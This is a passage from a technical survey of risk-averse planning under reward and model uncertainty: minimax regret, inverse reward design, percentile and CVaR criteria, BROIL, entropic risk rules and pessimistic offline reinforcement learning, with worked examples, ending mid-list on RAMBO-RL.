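Average regret is still useful for deciding what to find out. An averaging planner should give up at most 1.8, B's average regret, to learn the true model before it chooses. *Experimental Design for Controller Selection in Synthetic Biology* (Palanques-Tost, Weiss and Belta, 2026) uses this idea to choose among genetic circuits that regulate a cell. Its program picks the experiment that should most reduce the lowest average regret among the circuits, and stops when that regret falls below a threshold.

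The table shows how this differs from simply reducing uncertainty. Suppose one test would reveal whether θ2 is true and another whether θ3 is true. The test for θ2 gives more information on average (0.88 bits compared with 0.47), but it doesn't help here because B has the highest average whatever the result. The test for θ3 would let the planner switch to C when θ3 is true, which would reduce the average regret from 1.8 to 1.2. In three simulated case studies, Palanques-Tost and colleagues' method needed fewer rounds of experiments than one that reduced uncertainty about the model, with a similar success rate.

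### Unknown good things and questions for the designer

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues object that a robot using their own planner avoids every terrain with an uncertain reward, so it also avoids good things it doesn't recognise, "like a giant pot of gold". If the lava step in the earlier example were worth +20, the maximin planner would still take the detour and earn −8 instead of 18.

Minimax regret counts the missed gold as a loss, but this can remove the protection against lava. The detour's largest regret is 26, if the unfamiliar step is worth +20. The short route's largest regret is 14, if the step is worth −20, so the planner takes the short route. If the step could be worth −100 rather than −20 in the bad case, the short route's largest regret would be 94 and the planner would take the detour. Whether the robot enters unfamiliar terrain therefore depends on how the worst plausible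 harm compares with the best plausible gain, and in IRD the designer's prior sets both.

Neither rule can determine what the terrain is worth, so Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expect that the robot will need to ask the designer more questions. Lazzati and Metelli test whether the existing feedback is too weak by computing the smallest worst-case loss that any choice can guarantee and comparing it with a tolerable level. In planning, this loss is the minimax regret, which is 6 in the table. Feedback that ruled out θ3 would reduce it to 2.

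Regan and Boutilier had already used regret to choose questions. Each question is whether the reward for one action in one state is at least a given number, and the answer halves the range of possible values. Their program picks actions whose rewards have a wide range and that either the current policy or its strongest rival uses often. On 20 random MDPs, each with 50 unknown rewards, it found a provably optimal policy after fewer than 100 questions on average. The combined width of the ranges was still 68% of its original value, because few questions were about rewards that couldn't affect the choice of policy.

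*Active Inverse Reward Design* (Mindermann, Shah and colleagues, 2018) extends IRD by asking the designer questions. In its example, Alice's flight-booking program correctly picks a $7 non-stop daytime flight in training, although she forgot to penalize overnight flights. From this, IRD learns only that the $7 flight was best. The active method asks Alice to choose between two reward functions, one that would pick a $6 overnight flight and one that would pick an $8 daytime flight. Neither flight is the best available, but her answer reveals how much she dislikes flying overnight.

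In tests with simulated designers, asking as few as five questions about small sets of reward functions led to lower regret in new environments than ordinary IRD. Mindermann and colleagues planned with the posterior mean, so the improvement came from better information rather than caution. But the questions all concerned behaviour in one training environment, so if lava never occurs there, the answers can't reveal its reward.

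He and Dragan (2021), in *Assisted Robust Reward Design*, therefore let the program propose new environments. It looks for one where the designer's revised reward would reveal the most about the intended reward, and the designer then writes a reward that works there. In a simplified driving task, the current reward tended to fail in the proposed environments, and the car's behaviour in unseen environments improved faster. The method works best when the program can generate every kind of situation that will arise in use, because it can't propose an environment with lava if its simulator has none.

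*Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (Liampas, 2023) instead collects environments that the robot encounters in use. The program groups them into batches, asks the designer to compare reward functions in each environment, and carries the updated posterior over to the next batch. This lets the robot learn about features absent from training. Until the answers arrive, the robot plans with the lowest sampled reward in each state, or with the mean reward minus a multiple of its variance. It therefore still avoids an unfamiliar pot of gold at first, but it can collect the gold on later runs if the designer's answers show it is valuable.

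## Between the average and the worst case

In the table of three plans and three models, plan B has the highest posterior average value, and plan C has the best worst-case value. A maximin planner chooses plan C and gives up 4.2 points of average value to avoid a loss of 5 under a model with a probability of 0.1. Many planners would consider that too much to give up but would still want bad models to count for more than their probabilities. Several rules let planners choose how much extra weight to give those models.

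### The percentile criterion

One compromise is to set aside the worst few per cent of the posterior and maximise what the plan achieves in the rest. Delage and Mannor (2010), in *Percentile Optimization for Markov Decision Processes with Parameter Uncertainty*, studied this approach for MDPs with uncertain rewards and transition probabilities. The planner picks a permitted failure probability δ and solves:

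maximise y over π and y, subject to Pr(J(π, θ) ≥ y | D) ≥ 1 − δ.

For a fixed plan, the largest y that meets the constraint is the plan's value at risk. The planner doesn't have to choose a set of models first, because each plan may fall short in a different part of the posterior. In the table, the values at risk are:

| δ | Plan A | Plan B | Plan C | Plan chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.1 | −30 | −5 | 1 | C |
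| From 0.1 to below 0.4 | 2 | 6 | 2 | B |
| 0.4 or above | 10 | 8 | 2 | A |

Like the worst-case guarantee for a credible region, the criterion limits how often a plan may fall short but not by how much. Lobo, Ghavamzadeh and Petrik (2020), in *Soft-Robust Algorithms for Batch Reinforcement Learning*, point out that it also ignores the average. With δ = 0.1, plans A and C both score 2, although A averages 3.6 and C averages 1.9.

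Computing the value at risk of a single policy is easy. *Toward Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Robot Learning from Demonstration* (Brown and Niekum, 2017) gives the example of a hospital robot that lifts patients out of bed. Its factory policy may not suit a patient with a back injury, so an experienced person demonstrates the lift, and the program samples reward functions from the resulting posterior. It then computes the factory policy's regret under each one and sorts the results. With 1,000 independent samples, the 950th smallest regret estimates the level that the true regret exceeds with probability 5%. To be 95% confident despite sampling error, the program would report the 961st instead. Brown and Niekum chose a percentile because the average is less cautious, while the worst case depends on extreme reward functions that may not fit the demonstrations.

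### Why the best percentile is hard to find

Finding the policy with the best percentile is harder, partly because blending two good plans can lower the score. Suppose plan X earns 1 except under one model, where it loses 10, and plan Y earns 1 except under a different model, where it also loses 10. Each of these models has a probability of 0.08. With δ = 0.1, both plans score 1. Choosing between them with a fair coin gives an expected value of −4.5 under either bad model. The two models have a total probability of 0.16, which exceeds δ, so the blend scores −4.5, even though its worst-case loss is smaller than either plan's. A program that improves a policy in small steps can therefore get stuck far from the best one.

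Ordinary step-by-step planning also fails, because the percentile of a sum is generally not the sum of the percentiles. In *Markov Decision Processes with Value-at-Risk Criterion*, Xia and Pan (2025) split the problem in two. They first find the policy least likely to miss a fixed target, then search for the best target. Their rewards vary by chance within a known model, but the same idea applies to the plans in the table. Plan A reaches a target of 6 with probability 0.6, plan B reaches it with probability 0.9, and plan C never reaches it.

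Delage and Mannor found that some forms of the problem are efficiently solvable and others highly intractable. A normal posterior over reward weights gives an easy case. Each policy's value then has a normal distribution with some mean m(π) and standard deviation s(π), and for δ = 0.05 the criterion becomes

maximise m(π) − 1.64 s(π).

The mean is linear in the policy's expected feature totals and the standard deviation is convex in them, so every local maximum is also a global maximum.

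With uncertain transition probabilities, the general problem is NP-hard. Lobo and colleagues, whose percentile method did well in the pest-control test, approximate it by taking a percentile in every backup:

v(s) = max over a of VaR_δ′[ Σ p(s′) (r(s, a, s′) + γ v(s′)) ],

where VaR_δ′ is the value at risk with failure probability δ′, taken over posterior draws of p. Repeated backups converge, as with the robust Bellman equation, and if δ′ is small enough, the result is a lower bound on the overall percentile. *Evolving Robustness–Exploration Trade-off in Online Reinforcement Learning via Quantile Bayesian Risk MDPs* applies a similar equation while the program is still learning.

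### The average over the tail

CVaR, the average over the worst share α of the posterior, takes the size of the losses into account. To compute it, the planner subtracts from a cut-off ξ the average shortfall below it, divided by α, and keeps the highest result over all cut-offs. Rockafellar and Uryasev published a formula of this kind in 2000. For a list of models, the planner only has to try each of the plan's values as the cut-off ξ. For plan B and the worst 20%:

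- ξ = −5 gives −5.
- ξ = 6 gives 6 − 5 × (0.1 × 11) = 0.5.
- ξ = 8 gives 8 − 5 × (0.3 × 2 + 0.1 × 13) = −1.5.

The maximum is 0.5, which is the average over a tail made up of all of θ3, with probability 0.1, and an equal amount of probability from θ2. A simpler definition of CVaR averages every value at or below the value at risk, but it works only for continuous distributions. Plan B's value at risk is 6 here, and models with values of 6 or less account for 40% of the posterior probability. The simpler definition would therefore average over twice the intended share and give 3.25.

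| Share in the tail | Plan A | Plan B | Plan C | Plan chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | −30 | −5 | 1 | C |
| 20% | −14 | 0.5 | 1.5 | C |
| 25% | −10.8 | 1.6 | 1.6 | B or C |
| 50% | −2.8 | 4.2 | 1.8 | B |
| 100% | 3.6 | 6.1 | 1.9 | B |

The planner chooses C for tails narrower than 25% and B for wider ones. Near the threshold the two scores are almost equal, so a small change in α has little effect on the score even if it changes the plan. Under the percentile criterion, B's score jumps from −5 to 6 when δ reaches 0.1.

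CVaR is concave in the plan's values, so a blend of two plans scores at least as high as the weighted average of their scores. In the example, X and Y each have a CVaR of −7.8 over the worst 10%, while the coin toss between them has a CVaR of −4.5. CVaR is also a lower bound on the value at risk, which is the percentile at the edge of the same tail.

Applying CVaR to the outcomes of one fitted model does not protect against errors in that model. *Credal Machine Learning for Risk-Averse Decision Making* (2026) shows this by comparing two planners that both use CVaR to drive a simulated car to a target, with the option of a short route through a hazard. The planner with a single estimate was unsafe while it had few observations of the hazard. The other planner kept a set of plausible distributions for each cell, so it avoided the hazard even before observing a crash.

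### Mixing the average with the tail

A planner that maximises CVaR alone ignores how well a plan does outside the tail. Brown, Niekum and Petrik (2020), in *Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning*, combine it with the average in a method they call BROIL. The program infers a posterior over reward functions from demonstrations and maximises

λ E[J(π, θ)] + (1 − λ) CVaR_α(π).

At λ = 1 the program maximises the average, and at λ = 0 it uses only the tail. With the worst 20% as the tail, plan B scores 0.5 + 5.6λ and plan C scores 1.5 + 0.4λ, so the choice switches from C to B when λ rises above about 0.19. With the worst 5% as the tail, it switches at about 0.59. A value of λ therefore means little unless the planner also states the size of the tail. Papers differ in how they use α and λ. Brown and colleagues use α for the share outside the tail, as do Lobo, Ghavamzadeh and Petrik.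 The latter also put the weight λ on CVaR instead of the average.

When the transition probabilities are known, a linear program can find the best policy. Its main unknowns are the state-action frequencies u(s, a), the expected discounted number of times that the policy takes action a in state s. If rᵢ lists the rewards under sampled reward function i, the policy's value under that function is rᵢ · u, which is linear in u. The program solves:

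maximise λ Σ pᵢ (rᵢ · u) + (1 − λ) [ ξ − (1/α) Σ pᵢ zᵢ ],

subject to three kinds of constraint:

- zᵢ ≥ ξ − rᵢ · u and zᵢ ≥ 0 for each i, so zᵢ is the shortfall below the cut-off.
- Σₐ u(s, a) = p₀(s) + γ Σ P(s | s′, a′) u(s′, a′) for each state s, where p₀(s) is the probability of starting there and the last sum runs over all states s′ and actions a′. This makes the visits to a state equal to the starts there plus the discounted arrivals.
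- u(s, a) ≥ 0 for every state and action.

The policy then takes action a in state s with probability u(s, a) divided by the sum of u over all actions in s. For 50 states, five actions and 2,000 sampled reward functions, the program has 2,251 unknowns, far fewer than the number of possible policies. Unlike most tractable methods for uncertain transitions, this method doesn't need rectangularity, because all the reward functions share the same frequencies.

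The baseline version of the program first subtracts the demonstrator's value under each reward function, so it scores plans relative to the demonstrator. If the demonstrator had used plan B in the table, this version would select B for every λ.

### Replacing machines and interpreting a demonstration

Brown and colleagues first tested BROIL without demonstrations, on the problem of deciding when to replace machine parts. The machine ages through four states, and in each one the owner either replaces parts or does nothing. Doing nothing has a low average cost but a small chance of a very high one, and this chance grows as the machine ages. Brown and colleagues drew 2,000 reward functions from the prior and used the worst 1% as the tail.

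At λ = 1, the policy never replaced parts. As λ fell, it replaced them more often. At λ = 0, it sometimes replaced them in the second and third states and always in the fourth. The plotted results show a large improvement in CVaR for a small loss in average return. But the tail contained only 20 sampled reward functions, so the CVaR estimates are less precise than the averages. A planner who chooses a policy by its estimated CVaR and then reports that same estimate will also tend to overstate the policy's CVaR, as with the optimizer's curse.

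The second experiment used a grid of red and white cells with unknown rewards. A single demonstration reached the exit through white cells only, which suggested that red was worse, but not by how much. The demonstration also didn't cover the part of the grid where a shortcut led through red. Brown and colleagues drew 2,000 reward functions from the posterior and used the worst 5% as the tail.

The policy for the average reward took the shortcut. At λ = 0, the baseline version avoided red completely, while the version without a baseline still crossed one red cell. Some of the sampled reward functions penalised white cells heavily too, and red cells only slightly more, so under those functions a long detour over white was riskier than crossing red. Maximising the tail of the total reward therefore doesn't always produce behaviour that a person would recognise as careful.

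Both versions performed much better across the posterior than a maximin method and a method that ignores risk. The baseline version outperformed both methods in average return and CVaR, measured relative to the demonstrator. This is weak evidence that BROIL would achieve higher returns in practice, because its linear program maximises combinations of these two quantities. A test against a reward function that the program had not inferred would be more informative.

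### Policies for larger problems

The linear program needs a list of all states and actions and a known transition model. Javed, Brown and colleagues (2021), in *Policy Gradient Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning*, remove both requirements by improving a policy in small steps. In each round, the program:

1. runs the current policy and records its trajectories;
2. computes the average return of these trajectories under every sampled reward function;
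3. finds the cut-off ξ by trying each of these averages;
4. changes the policy to raise its return, giving more weight to reward functions at or below the cut-off.

The method multiplies the probability of each reward function above the cut-off by λ, and that of each of the others by λ + (1 − λ)/α. With λ = 0.8 and α = 0.05 (a 5% tail), the factors are 0.8 and 4.8, so a reward function in the tail counts six times as much as an equally probable one above the cut-off. The method needs more computation than ordinary policy-gradient learning but no extra trials in the environment.

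In one test, a simulated robot had to pick up trash and avoid a grey area. It learned from three comparisons between pairs of human demonstrations, which many reward functions could explain. The averages over ten training runs, with 100 test episodes each, included:

| Method | Trash collected | Steps in the grey area |
|---|---|---|
| Copying the better demonstrations | 3.4 | 2.7 |
| Planning for the mean reward | 1.6 | 1.2 |
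| BROIL by policy gradient | 8.4 | 0.1 |

The mean-reward planner used the same kind of posterior, so it differed from BROIL mainly in its decision rule. Its mean reward for being in the white area was about the same as for collecting trash, so it gained little by collecting any. Many sampled reward functions penalised the white area, and a robot that stayed there did badly under them. The BROIL policy therefore had to collect trash to do well in the tail. Javed and colleagues report the result for the best λ, 0.8, but a planner that doesn't know the true reward could not choose λ by comparing test results this way.

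### When the transition probabilities are uncertain

If the transition probabilities differ between models, the same policy produces different state-action frequencies in each one, and the linear program no longer works. Lobo, Ghavamzadeh and Petrik show that finding the policy with the best mix of average and CVaR is then NP-hard. For policies that don't randomise, they give an exact method that uses a yes-or-no variable for each state and action, but it is practical only for small problems. They note that not randomising can be preferable anyway, for example in medicine, where randomising treatment outside a trial may be unethical.

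For larger problems, they approximate the mix by a robust MDP, using the fact that the mix equals a worst case over reweighted posteriors. In BROIL's notation, with α as the tail share, an opponent may multiply each model's probability by any factor between λ and λ + (1 − λ)/α, as long as the new probabilities sum to one. With λ = 0.5 and a 20% tail, the factors range from 0.5 to 3. The worst weights for plan B are 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3, which give 3.3, the same as half of 6.1 plus half of 0.5.

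A planner can instead apply the risk measure at every step, but this sometimes amounts to assuming that a new model is drawn each time. Lobo, Ghavamzadeh and Petrik illustrate the difference with chemotherapy. A patient's current condition gives information about how the patient responds to treatment, but a policy can use it only if the response stays the same from step to step.

One experiment compared predicted with actual returns in an MDP with five states, three actions and 100 recorded transitions. When the planner used the observed frequencies as the model, the actual return was well below the prediction on average. Planning with the average model reduced the gap slightly, and averaging values across plausible models, with the true model treated as fixed but unknown, removed it. If the score gives any weight to CVaR, the actual return is on average at least as high as the score, provided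 the prior is correct.

Newer methods extend these objectives. *Bayesian Risk-Sensitive Policy Optimization For MDPs With General Loss Functions* (2025) applies a coherent risk measure, a class that includes CVaR, to the posterior and allows losses that are not sums of step-by-step costs. Existing methods for uncertain models typically rely on Bellman equations, which don't fit such losses in general. *Robust Bayesian Dynamic Programming for On-policy Risk-sensitive Reinforcement Learning* (2025) combines a risk measure for chance with one for model uncertainty. Its method updates the posterior between rounds of planning, so the effect of model uncertainty shrinks as data accumulate.

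### The exponential rule

The rules so far divide the posterior at a cut-off. A smoother alternative gives more weight to every model in which the plan does worse:

V_τ(π) = −(1/τ) log E[exp(−τ J(π, θ))], with τ > 0.

Eriksson and Dimitrakakis (2019), in *Epistemic Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning*, use this rule with β = −τ and take the expectation over the posterior. The scores for the table are:

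| τ | Plan A | Plan B | Plan C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near 0 | 3.6 | 6.1 | 1.9 |
| 0.1 | −9.1 | 5.1 | 1.9 |
| 1 | −27.7 | −2.7 | 1.8 |
| Very large | −30 | −5 | 1 |

The choice changes from plan B to plan C at τ ≈ 0.31. For small τ, the score is approximately E[J] − (τ/2) Var(J), the average minus a penalty for variance across models. At τ = 0.1, this approximation gives 5.4 for plan B, close to the exact 5.1. It is much less accurate for plan A, giving −3.3 instead of −9.1, because the variance doesn't fully reflect A's extreme loss.

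A model's probability matters at any finite τ, but not under the maximin rule. If θ3 had a probability of one in a million and the other two models kept their relative probabilities, B would score about 6.7 at τ = 1 and the planner would choose it.

Eriksson and Dimitrakakis tested the rule with two algorithms. On a grid with a list of models, the cautious and neutral policies behaved almost identically. In an option-pricing task, the policy with τ = 0.001 was overly cautious, while those with τ = 0.01 and 0.1 behaved much like an ordinary policy. This is the opposite of the expected order, since under the rule a smaller τ means less caution. Eriksson and Dimitrakakis say their gradient method needs lower variance for complex problems, so noise in training may explain the result.

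### Smooth ambiguity and distributions near the posterior

Klibanoff, Marinacci and Mukerji gave this approach a foundation in decision theory in 2005. Under their smooth ambiguity preferences, a person computes the expected utility of an act under each plausible model, applies an increasing function φ to each expected utility, and averages the transformed values over the models. If φ is concave, a model with below-average expected utility lowers the score more than a model equally far above the average raises it. Choosing φ(x) = −exp(−τx) gives the same ranking as the exponential rule.

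In Ellsberg's example, suppose the second urn holds either 40% or 60% black balls, with equal probability, and the person values money linearly. A $100 bet on black is worth $40 or $60. With τ = 0.05 per dollar, the exponential rule values it at about $47.60, and a bet on red has the same value. Both bets are worth less than the $50 for the known urn, so the rule reproduces the typical preference for the known urn without judging a bet only by its worst case.

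The exponential rule also equals a worst case over distributions near the posterior. Write p for the posterior, q for another distribution over the models, and KL(q‖p) = Σ q log(q/p) for the relative entropy, which is zero when q = p and grows as q moves away. Then

V_τ(π) = min over q of { E_q[J(π, θ)] + (1/τ) KL(q‖p) }.

An opponent may choose q to make the plan look bad but pays a penalty for moving away from p. To check the formula, let q* be the distribution proportional to p × exp(−τJ). Substituting it into the definition of relative entropy gives

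E_q[J] + (1/τ) KL(q‖p) = V_τ(π) + (1/τ) KL(q‖q*).

The last term is never negative and is zero at q = q*, so the minimum is V_τ(π). For plan B at τ = 0.1, the opponent changes the probabilities from 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 to about 0.45, 0.27 and 0.28. B's average falls to about 3.9, and the penalty adds 1.25, which gives the score of 5.1.

If the opponent instead faces a fixed limit of log(1/α) on the relative entropy, the result is the entropic value at risk (EVaR):

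EVaR_α(π) = max over τ > 0 of { V_τ(π) − (1/τ) log(1/α) }.

EVaR is never higher than CVaR for the same α and can be much lower. For plan B with α = 0.2, EVaR is about −3.4 and CVaR is 0.5. *RASR* (2022) uses both entropic measures to guard against model uncertainty and chance together. It gives an exact step-by-step method for the exponential rule in discounted MDPs and solves the EVaR problem by solving several exponential-rule problems.

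### Choosing the level of caution

The posterior can't determine α, λ or τ, because people with the same beliefs may accept different losses. Brown and colleagues leave the choice to the user's risk tolerance. In their examples, a self-driving car should treat an unfamiliar object on the road as a hazard, while a vacuum robot faces less risk from an unfamiliar floor pattern. They also warn against ignoring the average even when the stakes are high, since a car that does so might never merge onto a busy highway.

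The user's tolerance for risk is a reasonable basis for deciding how much risk to accept when the user bears both the gains and the losses, as the owner of a robot vacuum mostly does. But a self-driving car's passenger who is in a hurry might accept risks that fall on pedestrians. When the losses fall on other people, they, or a regulator acting for them, have a stronger claim than the user to set the limit. A programmer who tunes λ for the best average in a simulator is also deciding how much risk to accept, without consulting the user or the other people exposed to the loss.

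People can rarely say what λ they want, but they can compare plans. In the table, moving from B to C lowers the average by 4.2 and raises the average over the worst 20% by 1. Someone who accepts this exchange has a λ below 0.19. For larger problems, the planner can compute policies for many values of λ and show the average and the tail for each, as Brown and colleagues do for the machine.

To set τ in the exponential rule, the planner can ask someone what sure value they would accept in place of a plan worth 10 under one model and 0 under another, equally likely one. An answer of 3.8 corresponds to τ = 0.1, and an answer of 0.7 to τ = 1. The units of reward must then stay the same, because multiplying every reward by ten with τ fixed affects the choice in the same way as multiplying τ by ten. Under CVaR and the BROIL mix, multiplying all rewards by the same positive factor doesn't change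 the choice.

*Robust Risk Under Evolving Uncertainty* (2026) instead ties the opponent's limit to the program's epistemic uncertainty, so the program becomes less cautious as it learns. It does this for both relative entropy and the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far probability has to move between outcomes. The method can adjust caution automatically during a task, but someone still has to decide how large the limit should be for a given amount of uncertainty.

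## Approximating the worst case with penalties and ensembles

The methods so far need a posterior that the planner can list or sample from, and a way to find the worst model for a given plan. Neither is available for large neural networks. A network can have millions of adjustable numbers, called weights, and each setting of all the weights is a separate model θ. Computing the exact posterior would require adding up prior times likelihood over every setting. Finding the exact worst model is also impractical, because a search through the weights can stop at a model that is worse than its neighbours but far from the worst in the set. Researchers therefore replace the posterior with a few trained networks, and the exact minimum over models with a penalty or an approximate search.

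### Ensembles in place of a posterior

To build an ensemble, a program trains several networks separately on the same data. The networks start from different random weights and usually see the data in a different order, so their predictions differ. The planner gives each of the N networks a probability of 1/N and uses the spread of their predictions as a measure of epistemic uncertainty. The networks tend to agree where data are plentiful, but nothing in the training forces them to agree where data are missing. Ni, Derman and colleagues (2026), in *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism*, trained an ensemble on records of only one of two possible actions, and the networks' disagreement was about ten times as large for the unrecorded action as for the recorded one.

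An ensemble only crudely approximates the posterior. Even five true draws from the posterior in the table of three plans and three models would miss θ3 59% of the time, and trained networks aren't true draws. Its uncertainty estimates also have to be right in unfamiliar situations. *Revisiting Design Choices in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2021) points out that neural networks are hard to calibrate, meaning that their stated uncertainty often doesn't match how often they are wrong, and that a new policy will probably leave the region where the data came from. *Towards Optimism-Pessimism Trade-off in Model-based Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites more recent studies in which ensembles tended to be more accurate and better calibrated than the alternatives. Ensembles are therefore a reasonable default, but their spread isn't a guaranteed bound on the error.

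### How offline learning goes wrong

In offline reinforcement learning, a program learns a policy from a fixed dataset, such as medical records or logs of human driving, without trying anything out. One approach is to fit a model of the environment to the data and train a policy inside it. The policy then moves towards actions with a high predicted value, including some whose value the model overestimates because it has too little data. A program that could act in the environment would try those actions and correct the model, but an offline program can't. *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Planning* calls this problem distributional shift, because the policy visits situations that the dataset doesn't cover.

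Jin, Yang and Wang (2020), in *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?*, show that the problem arises even with a single choice. Suppose one action has a true value of 0.5 and 100 trials in the dataset, while ten others have a true value of 0 and one trial each. If every trial has normal noise with a standard deviation of 1, the average reward has a standard error of 0.1 for the good action and 1 for each of the others. Because of the optimizer's curse, made worse here by uneven data, a planner that picks the action with the highest average will choose a bad one about 97% of the time.

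### The lower-bound argument

Instead, the planner can rank actions by a lower confidence bound, which is the estimate minus a margin Γ that reflects the estimate's uncertainty. In the example, the planner picks a bad action about 10% of the time with a margin of two standard errors, and less than 1% of the time with a margin of three.

To see why this works, let μ(a) be the true value of action a and μ̂(a) its estimate, and suppose that no estimate is wrong by more than Γ(a). Let a* be the best action and â the one with the highest lower bound. Then

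μ(a*) ≤ μ̂(a*) + Γ(a*), and

μ(â) ≥ μ̂(â) − Γ(â) ≥ μ̂(a*) − Γ(a*).

Subtracting the second line from the first gives

μ(a*) − μ(â) ≤ 2Γ(a*).

The bound on the loss depends only on how well the data cover the best action. In the example, a margin of two standard errors limits the loss to 0.4. Every bad action would lose 0.5, so the planner must choose correctly whenever all eleven estimates are within their margins. They all are about 60% of the time, and the planner often chooses correctly even when they aren't. If the best action were one of those with a single trial, the bound would be 4, which is too large to be useful here.

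Jin and colleagues extend the argument to MDPs with H steps. Their method, pessimistic value iteration, works backwards from the last step. For each state and action, it estimates the reward plus the value of the next state, subtracts Γ, and keeps the result within the range of possible values. It then picks the action with the highest result. If all the estimates are within their margins with probability at least 1 − δ, then with at least that probability

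J(π*) − J(π̂) ≤ 2 Σₕ E_π*[Γₕ(sₕ, aₕ)],

where π* is the best policy, π̂ is the learned one, and both values are under the true model.

The proof tracks an error ι, the true value of one backup minus the value the planner assigned to it. Jin and colleagues show that the loss is at most the sum of ι along the path of π* minus the sum of ι along the path of π̂. The estimate is wrong by at most Γ and the planner subtracts Γ from it, so ι is between 0 and 2Γ. The sum along the path of π̂ therefore can't increase the loss, and the sum along the path of π* is at most the bound above. If the planner didn't subtract Γ, ι could be strongly negative along the path of π̂, which happens when a policy favors actions whose values are overestimated.

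The data therefore need to cover only the states and actions that the best policy visits. Earlier theory often required good coverage of every state and action, which real datasets rarely have. The data collector may have chosen actions in any way, as long as the rewards and transitions came from the environment in question. If K recorded runs cover the best policy's path well enough, the bound shrinks roughly as 1/√K.

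For MDPs whose rewards and transition probabilities are linear in known features, Jin and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can improve on this bound in the worst case, except by factors that depend on the number of features and steps. This doesn't show that pessimism maximizes average reward over a posterior. The margin in these MDPs is a multiple of the posterior standard deviation in a Bayesian linear regression, which is the theory's counterpart to the spread of an ensemble. But the multiple grows with the number of features and steps, which could make the planner extremely cautious.

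A tighter margin helps. *On the Statistical Complexity for Offline and Low-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning with Structures* (2025), a review of the theory, compares two margins for a state and action with n records. The first is about H/√n, where H is the number of steps in an episode. The second is about σ/√n, where σ is the standard deviation of the reward plus the next state's value. Suppose an episode has 100 steps with rewards of up to 1, n is 25 and σ is 5. Ignoring logarithmic factors, the first margin is 20 and the second is 1.

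### Subtracting a penalty from the reward

Earlier in 2020, Yu, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *MOPO*, had applied a similar idea to neural networks. Their program trains a policy in the learned model but replaces each predicted reward r̂ with

r̃(s, a) = r̂(s, a) − λu(s, a),

where u measures the model's uncertainty about what will happen after action a in state s.

Yu and colleagues prove that the penalised return is a lower bound on the true return if u is at least as large as the model's error. The error at one step can change the expected value of the next state by at most the largest possible value times the L1 distance between the predicted and true transition probabilities. If rewards lie between −r_max and r_max, no value exceeds r_max/(1 − γ) in magnitude. A penalty with λ = γr_max/(1 − γ) is therefore at least as large as the effect of the error at each step, and adding up the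 steps gives the lower bound. The learned policy's return is therefore at least that of any other policy π minus 2λ times the total uncertainty that π encounters in the model. The policy that collected the data should encounter little uncertainty, so the learned policy should do about as well as that policy or better.

With γ = 0.99 and rewards between −1 and 1, this λ is 99, so an L1 error of only 0.02 lowers the reward by nearly 2 per step, about twice the largest possible reward. Yu and colleagues also had no valid bound on the error of a neural network, so they set λ by hand. Prinster and colleagues describe a general difficulty with such weights. A user wants to keep risk below a stated level but can only set the penalty weight, and has to learn by trial and error which weight gives which risk.

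Each network in the ensemble predicts a normal distribution over the next state and reward, and u is the largest standard deviation that any of them predicts. This differs from disagreement between the networks, which Yu and colleagues tested only as a variant. *Revisiting Design Choices in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* classifies u as aleatoric uncertainty and describes another method that uses the largest difference between any two networks' predictions.

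Predicted spread and disagreement among the networks can diverge. If a planner in the Chain problem knows that action 1 succeeds with probability 0.8, the outcome of one attempt (1 for success, 0 for failure) still has a standard deviation of 0.4. A penalty on predicted spread would remain after a million trials, while a penalty on disagreement would almost vanish. Where data are missing, a penalty on predicted spread can instead be too small, because each network may confidently predict a different outcome.

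Yu and colleagues tested the method on 12 datasets from simulated robots, with scores scaled so that a random policy gets about 0 and an expert about 100. The table shows the average score over all 12 datasets and results for the three that mix expert runs with worse ones.

| Method | All 12 | Half-cheetah | Hopper | Walker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copying the recorded actions | 25.1 | 35.8 | 111.9 | 6.4 |
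| Learned model, no penalty | 23.5 | 9.7 | 56.0 | 7.6 |
| Learned model with penalty | 36.7 | 63.3 | 23.7 | 44.6 |

Adding the penalty raised the method's score on 11 of the 12 datasets. The exception was the hopper dataset in the table, where simple copying matched an expert and the penalised policy fell far short. *Reinforcement Learning based control of Cancer Chemotherapy treatments* (2026) also reports that the method often fails to recover expert-level performance present in the data, although in theory a well-tuned penalty should lead only to safe improvements.

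A policy trained with the penalty can still go beyond the recorded behaviour. In another test, Yu and colleagues used data from a simulated cheetah learning to run to train a policy that was rewarded for jumping. The policy scored 4,017 on average, compared with 1,809 for the best recorded run and 2,971 for the method without a penalty.

A more recent paper, *Towards Optimism-Pessimism Trade-off in Model-based Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning*, still uses the largest predicted standard deviation in the ensemble but drops the fixed λ. It treats optimism and pessimism as two separate objectives and trains a range of policies offline that balance them differently. When the program can later act in the environment, it chooses among these policies according to the state it is in.

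### When the spread is good news

A planner can apply a similar penalty to whole plans by maximising the average minus λ times the standard deviation across models. For the table of plans and models, this gives:

| | Average | Standard deviation | Score at λ = 1 | Score at λ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan A | 3.6 | 11.8 | −8.2 | −19.9 |
| Plan B | 6.1 | 3.8 | 2.3 | −1.5 |
| Plan C | 1.9 | 0.3 | 1.6 | 1.3 |

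The choice moves from B to C when λ reaches about 1.2. This resembles the effect of a narrower tail in CVaR, but the standard deviation also counts values above the average. Suppose a plan E is worth 2 under θ1 and θ2, and 30 under θ3. It is never worse than C and is 29 points better under θ3. Its average is 4.8 and its standard deviation is 8.4, so the rule ranks C above E for any λ above about 0.36. CVaR and the maximin rule both rank E above C. This problem does not arise if the values are roughly normally distributed, because the spread above the average then matches the spread below it.

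Like a rectangular set, a penalty at every step ignores hedges. In the coin example, the two bets together are worth 1 under both models. If the models are equally likely, each bet's value averages 0.5 across them, with a standard deviation of 0.3. With λ = 1, separate penalties reduce the total to 0.4, the same value that the rectangular set gave. A single penalty on the total would be zero.

### Training against an adversarial model

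A program can also search directly for a model under which the plan does badly, instead of penalising the reward. *RAMBO-RL* (Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes, 2022) starts from the maximin problem over all models that stay close to the best-fitting one on the recorded states and actions. The models can predict anything for other states and actions, so the worst case there can be very bad.

Their program first fits an ensemble to the data, and then repeats three steps:

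1. It simulates short runs that start from recorded states.
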